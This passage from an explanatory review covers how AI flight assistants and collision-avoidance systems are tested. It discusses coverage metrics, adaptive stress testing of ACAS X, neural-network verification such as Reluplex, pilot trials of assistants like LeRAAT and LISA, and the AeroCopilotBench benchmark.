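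Stefani and colleagues had this problem with their 1.97 million rows. Time to closest approach matched its target almost perfectly, but the test still rejected the match. The test is probably also less trustworthy here because it assumes that rows are independent. Many of these rows come from successive moments of the same simulated encounter, so they contain less information than the same number of independent rows would.

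To remove the effect of dataset size, the researchers used Cramér's V, which they define as √(χ² ÷ n), where n is the number of rows. For the 51–49 split, V is 0.02 whether there are 1,000 rows or a million.

The results for relative altitude show how far coverage and representativeness can differ. The data filled 89.65% of the altitude bins but clearly failed on representativeness, with a divergence of 1.04. Most of the simulated encounters took place within 500 feet of the intruder's height, while the target distribution spread them from 2,800 feet below it to 2,800 feet above.

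Cramér's V for altitude was 0.17, which the paper rates "good", but the published values do not fit the published formula. For time to closest approach, V was 0.0013, which would make χ² about 3.3 even with all 1.97 million rows. Chance alone typically produces a χ² of about 99 when there are 100 bins, so the data should have passed the chi-squared test easily, yet the paper says they failed it by many orders of magnitude. Elsewhere, the paper describes V as also adjusting for the 99 degrees of freedom. If the calculation also divided χ² by 99, V for altitude under the published formula would be 0.17 × √99, or about 1.7. This is above the "fail" limit of 0.4, so both measures would reject the altitude data.

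A failure can also mean that the target is wrong. Experts supplied the targets in this study, and Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the altitude target was probably too broad, because real encounters tend to occur at small height differences. They recommend replacing it with records of actual air traffic. Until someone does, the divergence of 1.04 measures how far the simulation is from an expert's assumption, and either could be the less realistic.

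Coverage figures also depend on the chosen domain. The paper on completeness used altitudes within 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the one on representativeness used 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Both drew on earlier simulations by the same group. Because the domains differ, the two papers' coverage figures are not directly comparable.

Checking one parameter at a time can also miss untested combinations. Suppose half of an airline's flights are at night and half are in cloud, and the tests have the same proportions. Both parameters match their targets, but if every night test is in cloud and every day test is in clear air, the assistant has never been tested on a clear night. The researchers leave such combinations to the separate check for completeness.

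### Shapes, densities and EASA's research projects

Developers can measure coverage without bins by treating each test as a point in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Hirschle and colleagues compared several ways to do this, and both DLR papers summarise their findings.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | Draws the tightest shape without dents around all the points | Counts empty space inside the shape as covered |
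| Hyperspheres | Draws a sphere of fixed radius around each point | Depends heavily on the radius, and can give more than 100% |
| Kernel density | Spreads each point into a smooth hill and adds the hills together | Shows where tests are sparse, but someone must decide how sparse is too sparse |

Four tests at the corners of a chart of height against speed would give 100% coverage by the convex hull measure, even with no tests in between. Hirschle and colleagues preferred kernel density because it can locate thinly tested regions and works better with many parameters. Bins are cruder, but a developer can turn an empty bin directly into a new test, and a reviewer can check the list of bins.

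EASA tried some of these ideas with industry before the DLR studies. In ForMuLA, a joint project with Collins Aerospace that reported in 2023, engineers examined a neural network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings. EASA notes that maintenance staff would use the output on the ground, so the task is much less urgent than advising a crew.

To check completeness, the ForMuLA team divided the domain into combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and looked at how many examples each contained. Stefani and colleagues point out that the team judged the result by eye and did not specify how fine the divisions should be. To check representativeness, the team used the chi-squared test and similar methods to compare the durations of parts of a flight with their targets. They found that a test could reject data that looked like a good match, and that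 changing the significance level could reverse the result.

The larger MLEAP project ran from 2022 to 2024, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. Its members found more than 80 methods for assessing data and chose about 20 for further testing. They applied the most promising to three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

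The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports that none of the tools measured completeness or representativeness directly. The consortium's reason is that measuring completeness objectively would require a developer to know everything the system may encounter.

The collision-avoidance task was the exception, because its data came from a table that already defined the correct response for every state in the domain. In slides from July, EASA (2024) describes this data set as complete but highly unbalanced, with more examples of sharp manoeuvres. The team questioned whether it was representative and whether a model could learn well from it. A model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding those examples makes the cases more common in the data than they are in reality.

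The photographs included 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes, and the final test had just three lightning images. The team created more images by altering existing ones, which filled the data space more densely but narrowed its spread. They found no change in which parts of the network responded to the images and concluded that the model was not learning from the additions, although an image count alone would have suggested a large improvement.

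### What a filled bin leaves untested

Developers who use the DLR method can separately check the system's advice in each filled bin, but one correct answer is weak evidence about the rest of the bin. In the VerticalCAS study, a bin covers 30 feet of height, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second of time. The network might advise a climb in one corner of the bin and a descent in another. Making the bins ten times finer in all three dimensions would reduce this risk without removing it, and would multiply the number of combinations by 1,000. For a small network, developers can sometimes prove mathematically what the network will advise throughout a bin.

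Bins describe an encounter as an engineer sees it, which may differ from how the network represents it internally. The network may represent encounters from distant bins almost identically, and encounters in the same bin may produce very different results. Stefani and colleagues therefore treat coverage of the network's internal representation as a separate task that their method does not attempt.

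They also suggest planting faults in the system to see whether the tests expose them. A developer could swap "left engine" and "right engine" in 20 of the assistant's answers. If the assessors notice only 15 of the swaps, some of the other answers they marked as correct are probably wrong too. Unlike coverage measures, this tests the assessors as well as the scenarios.

Coverage can also count outcomes alongside conditions. *WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving, includes categories for how the vehicles behaved and what kind of failure occurred. For an assistant, such categories might include giving no answer, choosing the wrong checklist or answering too late. The WM-Cov score is a weighted average of the coverage of single categories and the coverage of selected pairs, such as behaviour and failure. A developer should report the two parts separately, because the average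 can hide gaps in the pairs. With equal weights, 100% coverage of single categories and 60% coverage of pairs would give a score of 80%.

### Applying these measures to an assistant that reads text

Collision avoidance suits these methods unusually well, for reasons that don't apply to an assistant that reads messages and handbooks. VerticalCAS takes four numbers and its previous advice as input, and selects from a short list of responses. Physics limits what can happen next, and a simulation can establish whether the aircraft came too close.

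Many of the domain's parameters have no natural order. Events such as smoke, an engine failure and a sick passenger cannot be ordered the way engines can be ordered by age. Stefani and colleagues exclude categories that developers cannot place on a scale, which rules out the list of events. T-way coverage can handle such categories because it needs only distinct values. A developer could use it for events, flight phases and weather, and use numerical bins for height and speed.

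Wording is harder to divide up. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages. Most are nonsense, but no physical law separates the messages a pilot might say from the rest. A crew could report the same fault as "we've lost number two" or "the right engine has quit", and an assistant that understands one may misunderstand the other.

Engineers can turn text or speech into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar items close together, and then look for empty regions. The MLEAP team tried this to measure whether a set of speech recordings was complete, but none of the four types of speech embedding it tested captured meaning, according to EASA. The MLEAP Consortium concluded that existing methods covered classification reasonably well but transcription much less so. Newer models may represent meaning better, but closeness would still be an unreliable guide to safety.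 "Shut down the left engine" and "shut down the right engine" differ by one word, and shutting down the wrong engine could leave an aircraft with no thrust.

An emergency also unfolds over time, and the assistant's advice affects what happens next. If the crew diverts on its advice, they will face a different airport, different weather and new radio calls. The starting conditions of a test therefore cover only part of the scenario. To measure the rest, a developer would have to define bins for the order of events, the crew's replies and the advice already given, and each would multiply the number of combinations.

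A developer can still usefully measure coverage of the parts of the domain that have clear values. One method that MLEAP tested searches for the broadest combinations with no data. For the four tests at the start of this section, it could report "engine failure with smoke" as a single gap, without listing every version by day, by night and at each height. A pilot could then decide which gaps matter.

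All of these measures take the defined domain for granted, but research on automated driving offers a way to question it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. One calculates how much of the domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the other calculates how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios.

For an assistant, a developer could take 1,000 incident reports and try to match each one to an event on the list. If 970 match, the other 30 are candidates for new entries. The result depends on how strictly the developer matches reports to events, because an entry as broad as "system fault" could match nearly every report while giving the assistant almost no guidance.

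## Simulation search and formal proof

A program can choose some of the tests by searching a simulation for situations in which the system fails. Engineers can also prove mathematically that the system behaves correctly for every input in a stated region, which makes individual tests there unnecessary.

Researchers have tried both simulation search and formal proof on ACAS X, the collision-avoidance standard that replaces TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. Failure is easy to define for these systems. It means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

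### Simulating other aircraft

The simulation needs other aircraft that fly realistically. Engineers generate them with an encounter model, which gives the probabilities of different movements when aircraft are close together. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers built such models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They found the encounters in the tracks, then fitted one set of probabilities to the starting positions and speeds and another to the changes from one moment to the next. The models also preserve relationships between variables, such as how aircraft tend to fly faster at greater heights.

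Engineers can draw as many encounters from the model as they like, but few end in a near collision. If the chance of one is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of simulated encounters. Engineers can sample dangerous encounters more often and correct the estimate afterwards, but it is hard to know in advance which encounters to favour.

### Searching for the most likely failure

In adaptive stress testing, a program learns which encounters to favour. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a series of decisions. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by the other aircraft, and the simulator calculates what happens next. The program receives a reward at every step and learns to choose disturbances that increase its total reward.

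| Moment in the simulated flight | Reward |
|---|---|
| The flight ends in a failure | A large fixed number, R |
| The flight ends without a failure | −d, where d is the closest the aircraft came |
| Any earlier step | log p, where p is the probability of the chosen disturbance |

The second row helps the program improve before it has found any failure, because the reward is higher for a pass at 600 feet than for one at 6,000. The third row steers the search toward likely failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path to failure with the highest total is the most probable one.

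Suppose one path to a collision needs three slightly unusual turns, each with a probability of 0.1, so the path has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Another needs two ordinary turns, each with a probability of 0.5, and one freak manoeuvre with a probability of 0.001, so its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025. The first path scores higher because it is more likely. Without the third row, the program might keep returning freak manoeuvres that no system could handle. R also has to be large enough, or an ordinary, harmless flight could score higher than an unlikely collision.

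Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances tried so far. It spends most of its time on promising branches but sometimes tries neglected ones. The program chooses the starting numbers (seeds) for the simulator's random number generator, and can repeat any flight exactly by reusing its seeds. It does not need access to the internal state of the system it is testing, which was essential because the FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid that state. The developer of a flight assistant would have the same difficulty with another company's language model.

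### What the search found in ACAS X

The simulated aircraft all carried a prototype of ACAS X and had perfect sensors. Their pilots always followed its instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction.

The team searched 100 starting situations with two aircraft, simulating 2,000 flights for each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found a near collision in 25 of 100 situations. The team deliberately chose dangerous starting situations and the search then made them worse, so these results are not failure rates. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near collisions in two-aircraft encounters.

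Most of the near collisions had several causes. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed altitudes during the five seconds before one pilot responded to the advice. When that pilot began to climb as instructed, the other aircraft was already above. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but too late. Other cases involved very steep climbs, or a pilot who briefly flew opposite to the advice before following it.

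With three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in the design. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. In rare encounters, each of the three aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, and none moved out of the way. The search found this flaw without guidance on where to look, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it when the researchers reported it. Lee and colleagues explain how unlikely the other failures are, but not whether anyone had foreseen them.

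The ranking of failures depends on how accurate the simulator's probabilities are. Some near collisions happened because an aircraft flying level suddenly climbed or descended towards another. Lee and colleagues think this is even rarer in reality than in their model, partly because the simulator left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. In the 82 two-aircraft situations where the program found no near collision, either none was possible or the program missed it.

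The same method can compare two systems. The team ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the program when only one of them failed. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting situations, 27,000 in total. In 28 of these, only ACAS X had a near collision. The reverse search found 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall, but it tends to warn later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing steeply. After updating an assistant's language model, a developer could use this kind of search to look for emergencies that the old version handled well and the new one does not.

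### Searching for failures in language models

Adaptive stress testing has since spread beyond collision avoidance. The 2025 review by Katz and colleagues mentions its use on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to test language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. The search can hide any of four kinds of sensor data, add noise, shuffle the details, remove worked examples from the prompt, or switch between cautious and aggressive driving instructions. There are 15 ways to leave at least one kind of sensor data available, and each of the other four choices doubles the total, giving 15 ×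 2⁴ = 240 settings. Testing every setting five times in 20 traffic situations would take 24,000 answers and could cost more than $100, so the search tries only the promising settings.

The researchers score each setting by how bad the model's answers are, and reward the search for making the score worse. One version of the score measures how much the answers disagree with each other, so it can detect when a model is unsure but not when it is consistently wrong. If an assistant told the crew five times out of five to shut down the left engine when the right one had failed, its answers would agree perfectly. Another version uses the simulator's rating of each action, so it can detect consistent mistakes, but a developer would first need a simulator that can rate advice.

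The search differs from the ACAS X work in two other important ways. It does not favour likely failures, although Chakraborty and colleagues suggest penalising sensor failures that rarely happen. It also freezes the traffic at one moment and changes only the information the model receives about it, so it would not find cases where an assistant's reasonable first answer leads the crew into a situation where its second answer is dangerous.

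Extra information can also mislead a language model. *Adaptive Distraction* describes a tree search that adds distracting text to a question without changing its meaning or correct answer. Across four benchmarks, the distractions reduced the performance of mainstream models by more than 45% on average. During an emergency, an assistant may receive alarms and radio calls unrelated to the main problem, and a developer could use a similar search to find the ones that mislead it.

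A search for the most likely failure may return many versions of the same one. For a flight assistant, ten different failures would usually be more useful than a hundred examples of the same misheard runway number. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes a shift in the field from finding any failure to finding a variety of them. *ProbeLLM* presents a way to search for failures in language models that divides its budget between looking for new kinds of failure and exploring known ones.

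Realistic simulation is slow, which limits how many situations a program can try. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) describes a model that quickly estimates how close a drone will come to an obstacle. The researchers plan to use it to guide future searches, so only the most dangerous cases need a full simulation. An assistant's developer could do something similar with a program that predicts which advice pilots would reject, but wrong predictions could steer the search away from real failures.

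### Proving that collision-avoidance advice is safe

A simulation search cannot establish that no failure exists, however long it runs. A formal proof can do so within limits, by showing that the output has a stated property for every input in a stated region. Engineers have to define both the region and the property precisely.

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) started from the movement of the aircraft and worked out a "safe region" for each instruction. This region contains all the positions and speeds of the two aircraft from which following the instruction would prevent a near collision.

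For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and will be within 500 feet horizontally in ten seconds. ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft has reached the required rate, which takes about three seconds, the height gained after t seconds is

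25 × t − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet

If the pilot reacts at once, the aircraft gains about 211 feet in ten seconds and passes safely above the other. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the aircraft gains only about 86 feet in the remaining five. That is less than the required 100 feet, so the same instruction is now unsafe. The researchers' model is stricter than this example because it allows the pilot to accelerate in the wrong direction during the delay.

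The team used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that the safe regions were correct for any values of speed, distance and delay that fit the model. They then compared the regions with the table in which ACAS X stores its advice, which covers a grid of 648,591,384,375 situations. With a three-second delay, the advice was either safe or could not be improved in 97.7% of them. That figure includes situations in which no instruction could have prevented a near collision. In the other 2.3%, about 15 billion situations, the team could not prove the table's advice safe, although a provably safe alternative existed.

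Many of these 15 billion counterexamples may be false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. But at least one revealed a real weakness. In that case, one aircraft was climbing and would have safely crossed the other's altitude, but ACAS X told the pilot not to climb, which put the two on a collision course. The researchers traced this mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that part of the system. This is better evidence than the three-aircraft case that an automated method can find a problem the designers had not dealt with.

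The comparison covered only the points on the grid. Between them, ACAS X blends the values from the surrounding points, and Jeannin and colleagues show that this can produce an instruction that is not the best choice at any of those points. A complete proof would also have to cover the spaces between the points.

It would also have to allow for more complicated flying. The model has one other aircraft, which flies in a straight line and has no collision-avoidance system. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the proof to later instructions. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer point out that analyses of both TCAS and ACAS X had severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre. They model the encounter as a game because the other pilot's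 decisions are unpredictable.

One such proof, for ACAS X, required hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022). The paper's own method derives the formula for the safe region automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer an existing safety proof to a related model, which could save engineers from starting the proof again when they change a design.

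### Proving properties of a neural network

ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, gives turning instructions. Its lookup table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. Together, the networks take up less than three megabytes, but unlike the table, they have no grid of stored answers to check.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives a way to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Once we know which units receive positive numbers, the rest of the calculation is a set of linear equations. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to check one by one.

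Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. It begins by letting some units violate their rule, then corrects them gradually. It considers a unit's positive and negative cases separately only when it has to, and one choice often settles many other units. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved the property. The table gives some of the results, with times rounded to the nearest hour.

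| Situation | Required advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks in each version | 11 hours |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for one network | 5 hours |
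| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Unfinished for one network | Not given |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or another weak left turn | Counterexample in one network | 11 hours |

The researchers had already seen the problem in the last row during simulations, and planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, failed in 35 networks. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, so the error was in the property. A proof can also mislead if engineers prove a property that is too weak to keep the aircraft safe.

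Reluplex can also show whether small changes in the input affect the advice. Around one test point, it proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the network's scaled inputs altered the advice, but it found a change of at most 0.05 that did. Such proofs address the weakness of bin counting in the VerticalCAS study, where a single test could fill a bin and leave the rest of it unchecked. However, Reluplex rounded its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully guarantee its results.

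### Larger networks and repeated decisions

Researchers have since worked on making proof tools faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an annual contest that includes problems from ACAS Xu. A tool gets at most six hours for each set of problems, whereas Reluplex spent about 50 hours proving a single property of one ACAS Xu network. The contest gives 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

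The tools also now handle more kinds of network. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It calculates limits on what the network can output for a region of inputs, and divides the region into smaller pieces when the limits are too loose. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Another tool in the contest, NNV, has a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Kaulen and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

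A tool that supports transformers may still be unable to verify a complete language model. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 connections if its 300 units are spread evenly over its six internal layers. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the small models that Chakraborty and colleagues tested, has about three billion adjustable numbers, roughly 230,000 times as many. Even with a fast enough tool, engineers would still have to define the region and the property. They can easily specify every height between 1,000 and 2,000 feet, but it is much harder to specify every way a pilot might report smoke, or what all good answers have in common.

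Most of these proofs also concern one answer at a time. Suppose a network keeps alternating between left and right turns, a second apart. Each instruction might be allowed in its own situation, yet the aircraft could fly straight into the danger. To rule this out, engineers have to combine the network with a model of how the aircraft moves and prove that the whole sequence is safe. The contest tool CORA can do this for some systems. For example, it can prove that a network keeps a car at a safe distance from others for a limited time. For a flight assistant, the model would also have to include the crew, who may follow the assistant's advice late, partly or not at all.

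A more practical option is to formally verify a small program that checks the advice. Jeannin and colleagues suggested comparing each ACAS X instruction with the safe regions and replacing it if necessary. In a flight assistant, a conventional program could block any advice to shut down the only working engine. Engineers could prove that this program works, provided it receives correct information about the engines, without proving anything about the language model. They would still need to anticipate each kind of dangerous advice.

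### What the simulator or formal model leaves out

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic control instruction that conflicted with TCAS's advice. An encounter model of the kind used for ACAS X cannot produce this event because it generates aircraft paths but no controller who could contradict the system. The pilots in Lee and colleagues' simulator always obey ACAS X eventually, so a longer search would not find this event either. The proof by Jeannin and colleagues also assumes that the pilot follows the system's instruction, so it is still correct but does not apply to this collision.

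Engineers know to add a controller to the simulator because of Überlingen. They would not know what to add for an event that nobody has thought of. A longer search or a more powerful proof tool therefore does little to make the definition more complete.

Even so, search can find combinations nobody thought of, as long as somebody has modelled the parts. It can find an encounter in which two aircraft turn towards each other and cross in height while a pilot is reacting, without anyone having to describe that encounter first. Similarly, if a simulator for a flight assistant included engine failures, runway changes and returns to the airport, a search might find the case left empty in the pilots' table, in which a runway change just after take-off is followed by an engine failure.

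A developer who has tested a million points in a region may still worry about the points in between. A correct proof removes that worry for the whole region, including combinations too rare to appear in any sample.

The developers of ACAS X also used real flights to check their models. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, they flew 279 scripted encounters and used the results to correct both the simulation and the system. They then tested a more mature version in airline-style operations across the United States for nine months, and found that the traffic alerts and the tracking of other aircraft still needed changes. An assistant's developer would need similar evidence from real pilots, because a simulated crew that always understands the advice could hide many of the assistant's failures.

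## Pilot trials and benchmarks of AI assistants

Several teams have tested AI assistants with pilots, usually on two or three scenarios. Another team tested language models without a crew, in a simulated cockpit that can run the same emergency many times. Trials with pilots can show what a crew does with the advice, while a benchmark can include far more emergencies. In most of these tests, the people who built the assistant also chose the scenarios, or the testers took the correct answers from a handbook, so the tests could have the same gaps as the assistant's design.

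### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots are a useful comparison for AI flight assistants because they also prepare for a fixed list of emergencies. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency that took the same form as in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before.

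*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (2023) describes an experiment that tested pilots on a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The experiment presented these standard training events without the usual cues, and many pilots could not reliably recognise them. It did not test unanticipated events. A developer who tests an assistant on one textbook engine failure could similarly overestimate how well it handles engine failures in general.

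The review suggests that surprise or startle may have impaired the pilots' performance. Software does not get startled, so an assistant might cope well when a crew is struggling. Geven instead emphasises that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms. A model that has learned mainly from textbook descriptions might also lack that skill. To test this, a developer could present the same engine failure as a clear alert, as a bang and vibration with no alert, and as a flight attendant's report of flames.

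### Assistants in trials with pilots

The table lists five trials whose scenarios are at least partly public. The number of pilots includes those who flew without the assistant or with a different one.

| Assistant | Pilots | Scenarios | Origin of the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's iPad tool | 24 | Two flights with system failures | Custom-made for the trial |
| LeRAAT | 3 | Fuel imbalance; two failed hydraulic pumps | The developers' own demonstration |
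| Diversion assistant | 32 | Engine failure; sick passenger; closed airport | Incident reports, a difficult route and a pilot's experience |
| LISA | 23 | Engine losing power on take-off; take-off from a hot mountain airport | Two real accidents |
| AdaptiveCoPilot | 8 | Checklist before a flight | A real helicopter checklist |

Stanford's tool, which searches manuals, is one of the few that pilots have tried in a real aircraft. Beach reports that US Air Force pilots flew a Learjet 25 once with the tool and once without it, so that the team could compare their workload, their decisions and how well they diagnosed ambiguous failures. The comparison depends on how the team arranged the flights, because a pilot who repeats a scenario already knows the fault, and two different scenarios may not be equally hard.

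FlightGlobal describes the pilots as test pilot students, who may question an assistant more than an airline crew would. The team tested rare and cascading failures only in a simulator because they were too dangerous to attempt in flight. In January 2026 the researchers were still analysing the results, and they do not appear to have published the planned full paper.

The same laboratory had earlier built LeRAAT and connected it to a simulated Airbus A320neo (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, *LeRAAT*, 2025). When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the software collects data on the aircraft, weather and nearby airports, finds the ten most relevant passages in the manuals, and sends everything to a language model (GPT-4o). Three professional pilots flew the two scenarios and particularly liked its suggestions of where to divert.

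Schlichting and colleagues noticed that pilots who followed the advice resolved the situation faster than those who did not. The trial had three pilots, so one group had two pilots and the other had one. A crew can also carry out wrong advice quickly, so a developer would need to measure the quality of the outcome as well as the time taken.

### When the assistant leaves something out

The diversion study by Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing an omission in an assistant's guidance. On a simulated flight to Hamburg, pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The assistant recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good connections to Hamburg. It took no account of traffic, although many other flights would also divert to Hanover, and the airport had filled up in the real event behind the scenario.

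Eight pilots used each version of the software. The table shows how many chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Pilots who overlooked the traffic |
|---|---|
| Airport information only | 1 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems at each airport | 4 of 8 |
| Recommended airports | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the result for pilots given recommendations alone differed from the first row by more than chance would easily explain. The researchers had told the pilots that the assistant's recommendations were based only on what its table showed, yet six of the eight in this group still missed the traffic. The other two had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options first.

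When an unanticipated event exposes a gap in the software's design, the pilot can sometimes make up for it. If recommendations make the pilot less likely to do so, a developer cannot assume that the crew will catch whatever the assistant omits. The omission in this case was deliberate, since Zhang and colleagues knew about the traffic and made the weather at the alternatives slightly worse to make Hanover more tempting.

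The assistant was a hand-tuned scoring formula, so the study provides little evidence about how often a language model would make such an omission. The assistant also had benefits in the engine-failure scenario, where pilots using any of the three AI versions chose an airport 85 to 119 seconds sooner on average than those with only airport information, and nearly all of them chose the same airport.

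### Wrong advice despite having the manual

*A Pilot Study*, presented in 2025 by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared two assistants in a simulated light aircraft at Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. One group of pilots could question Claude 3 Opus, an older language model that could search the aircraft's manual and other documents. The other group had LISA, which monitored the flight, compared it with past accidents and near-accidents, and gave short warnings without being asked.

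In the first scenario, the engine was not reaching full power, and the only sign was a reading of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650. The safe response was to abandon the take-off. All 11 pilots in the Claude group took off and crashed, while 80% of those with LISA avoided the accident. A pilot who has not noticed the low reading has no reason to ask about it, so an assistant that only answers questions could do little to help.

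In the second scenario, the engine worked but the hot, thin air made it hard to climb. Everyone with LISA cleared the mountains, compared with four of the 11 pilots in the other group. Nine of those 11 had stopped asking Claude questions. The other two asked about the flaps, and Claude gave them the wrong setting, which contributed to their crashes. Most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended, but this aircraft's manual required them to be up in these conditions.

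Claude could search that manual, so a missing document did not cause the wrong answer. Testers therefore cannot treat an event as covered just because the assistant has access to the right procedure. Current language models are much more capable than Claude 3 Opus, so this result is a weak guide to how often they would make the same mistake.

LISA's success is also hard to generalise. Arnold and colleagues modelled the scenarios on two real accidents, and LISA's knowledge came from accident reports. They do not describe withholding the reports on those two accidents from LISA, so the trial cannot show how it would handle an event with no close match in the records. A stricter trial would have removed those reports and any similar ones before the pilots flew.

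### Routine tasks, workload and flying hours

Most of the other trials focused on how pilots work with an assistant. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that estimates a pilot's mental workload from blood oxygen in the front of the brain, then adjusts the amount and type of guidance. The test used virtual reality and covered nine procedures from a Black Hawk helicopter's pre-flight checklist. The pilots had received the checklist beforehand, and the test included no emergency.

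Pilots made about 36% fewer errors with a paper checklist and an error alarm than with the adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent. Yet in interviews, pilots praised the guidance for helping them find and correct mistakes. Their opinions can help developers improve the display, but they are not evidence that the guidance made flying safer.

European researchers have also moved from simulators to aircraft. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* (2025) announced the first crewed flights of a digital co-pilot from the DARWIN project, which included simulated emergencies. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the JARVIS project team tracked pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight and studied their workload in simulator trials of AIR-DA. These measurements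 can show whether an assistant distracts the crew, but not whether it would give sound advice in other emergencies.

More recently, EconoTimes' *Beacon AI Says Murdock Logged 20 Hours on U.S. Air Force Tankers* reports that Beacon AI's assistant Murdock spent 20 hours aboard US Air Force tankers on five flights in August and September 2026. Flights like these can expose practical problems, such as poor radio reception or a screen that is hard to read in sunlight, but 20 hours are far too few to estimate how the assistant would perform in rare emergencies.

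The public accounts of these trials describe no event that was new to an assistant's designers. LeRAAT's developers used the same two scenarios to demonstrate and evaluate it. In the diversion and LISA studies, the researchers who built the assistants also wrote the scenarios. Beach does not say who wrote the two Learjet scenarios.

### AeroCopilotBench

A benchmark can cover more emergencies than a trial because it doesn't need pilots. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The model acts as the monitoring pilot, reading instruments and operating switches through software commands while an imaginary captain flies.

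The simulated cockpit has three kinds of state. The model can read instruments, such as oil pressure, but cannot change them directly. It can read and set controls, such as the fuel pump. Hidden states, such as whether a fire is still burning, change only when the model has met certain conditions. To put out a fire, the model therefore has to switch off the right equipment and use the extinguisher, not just state that the fire is out. It then has to check the warnings to find out whether this worked.

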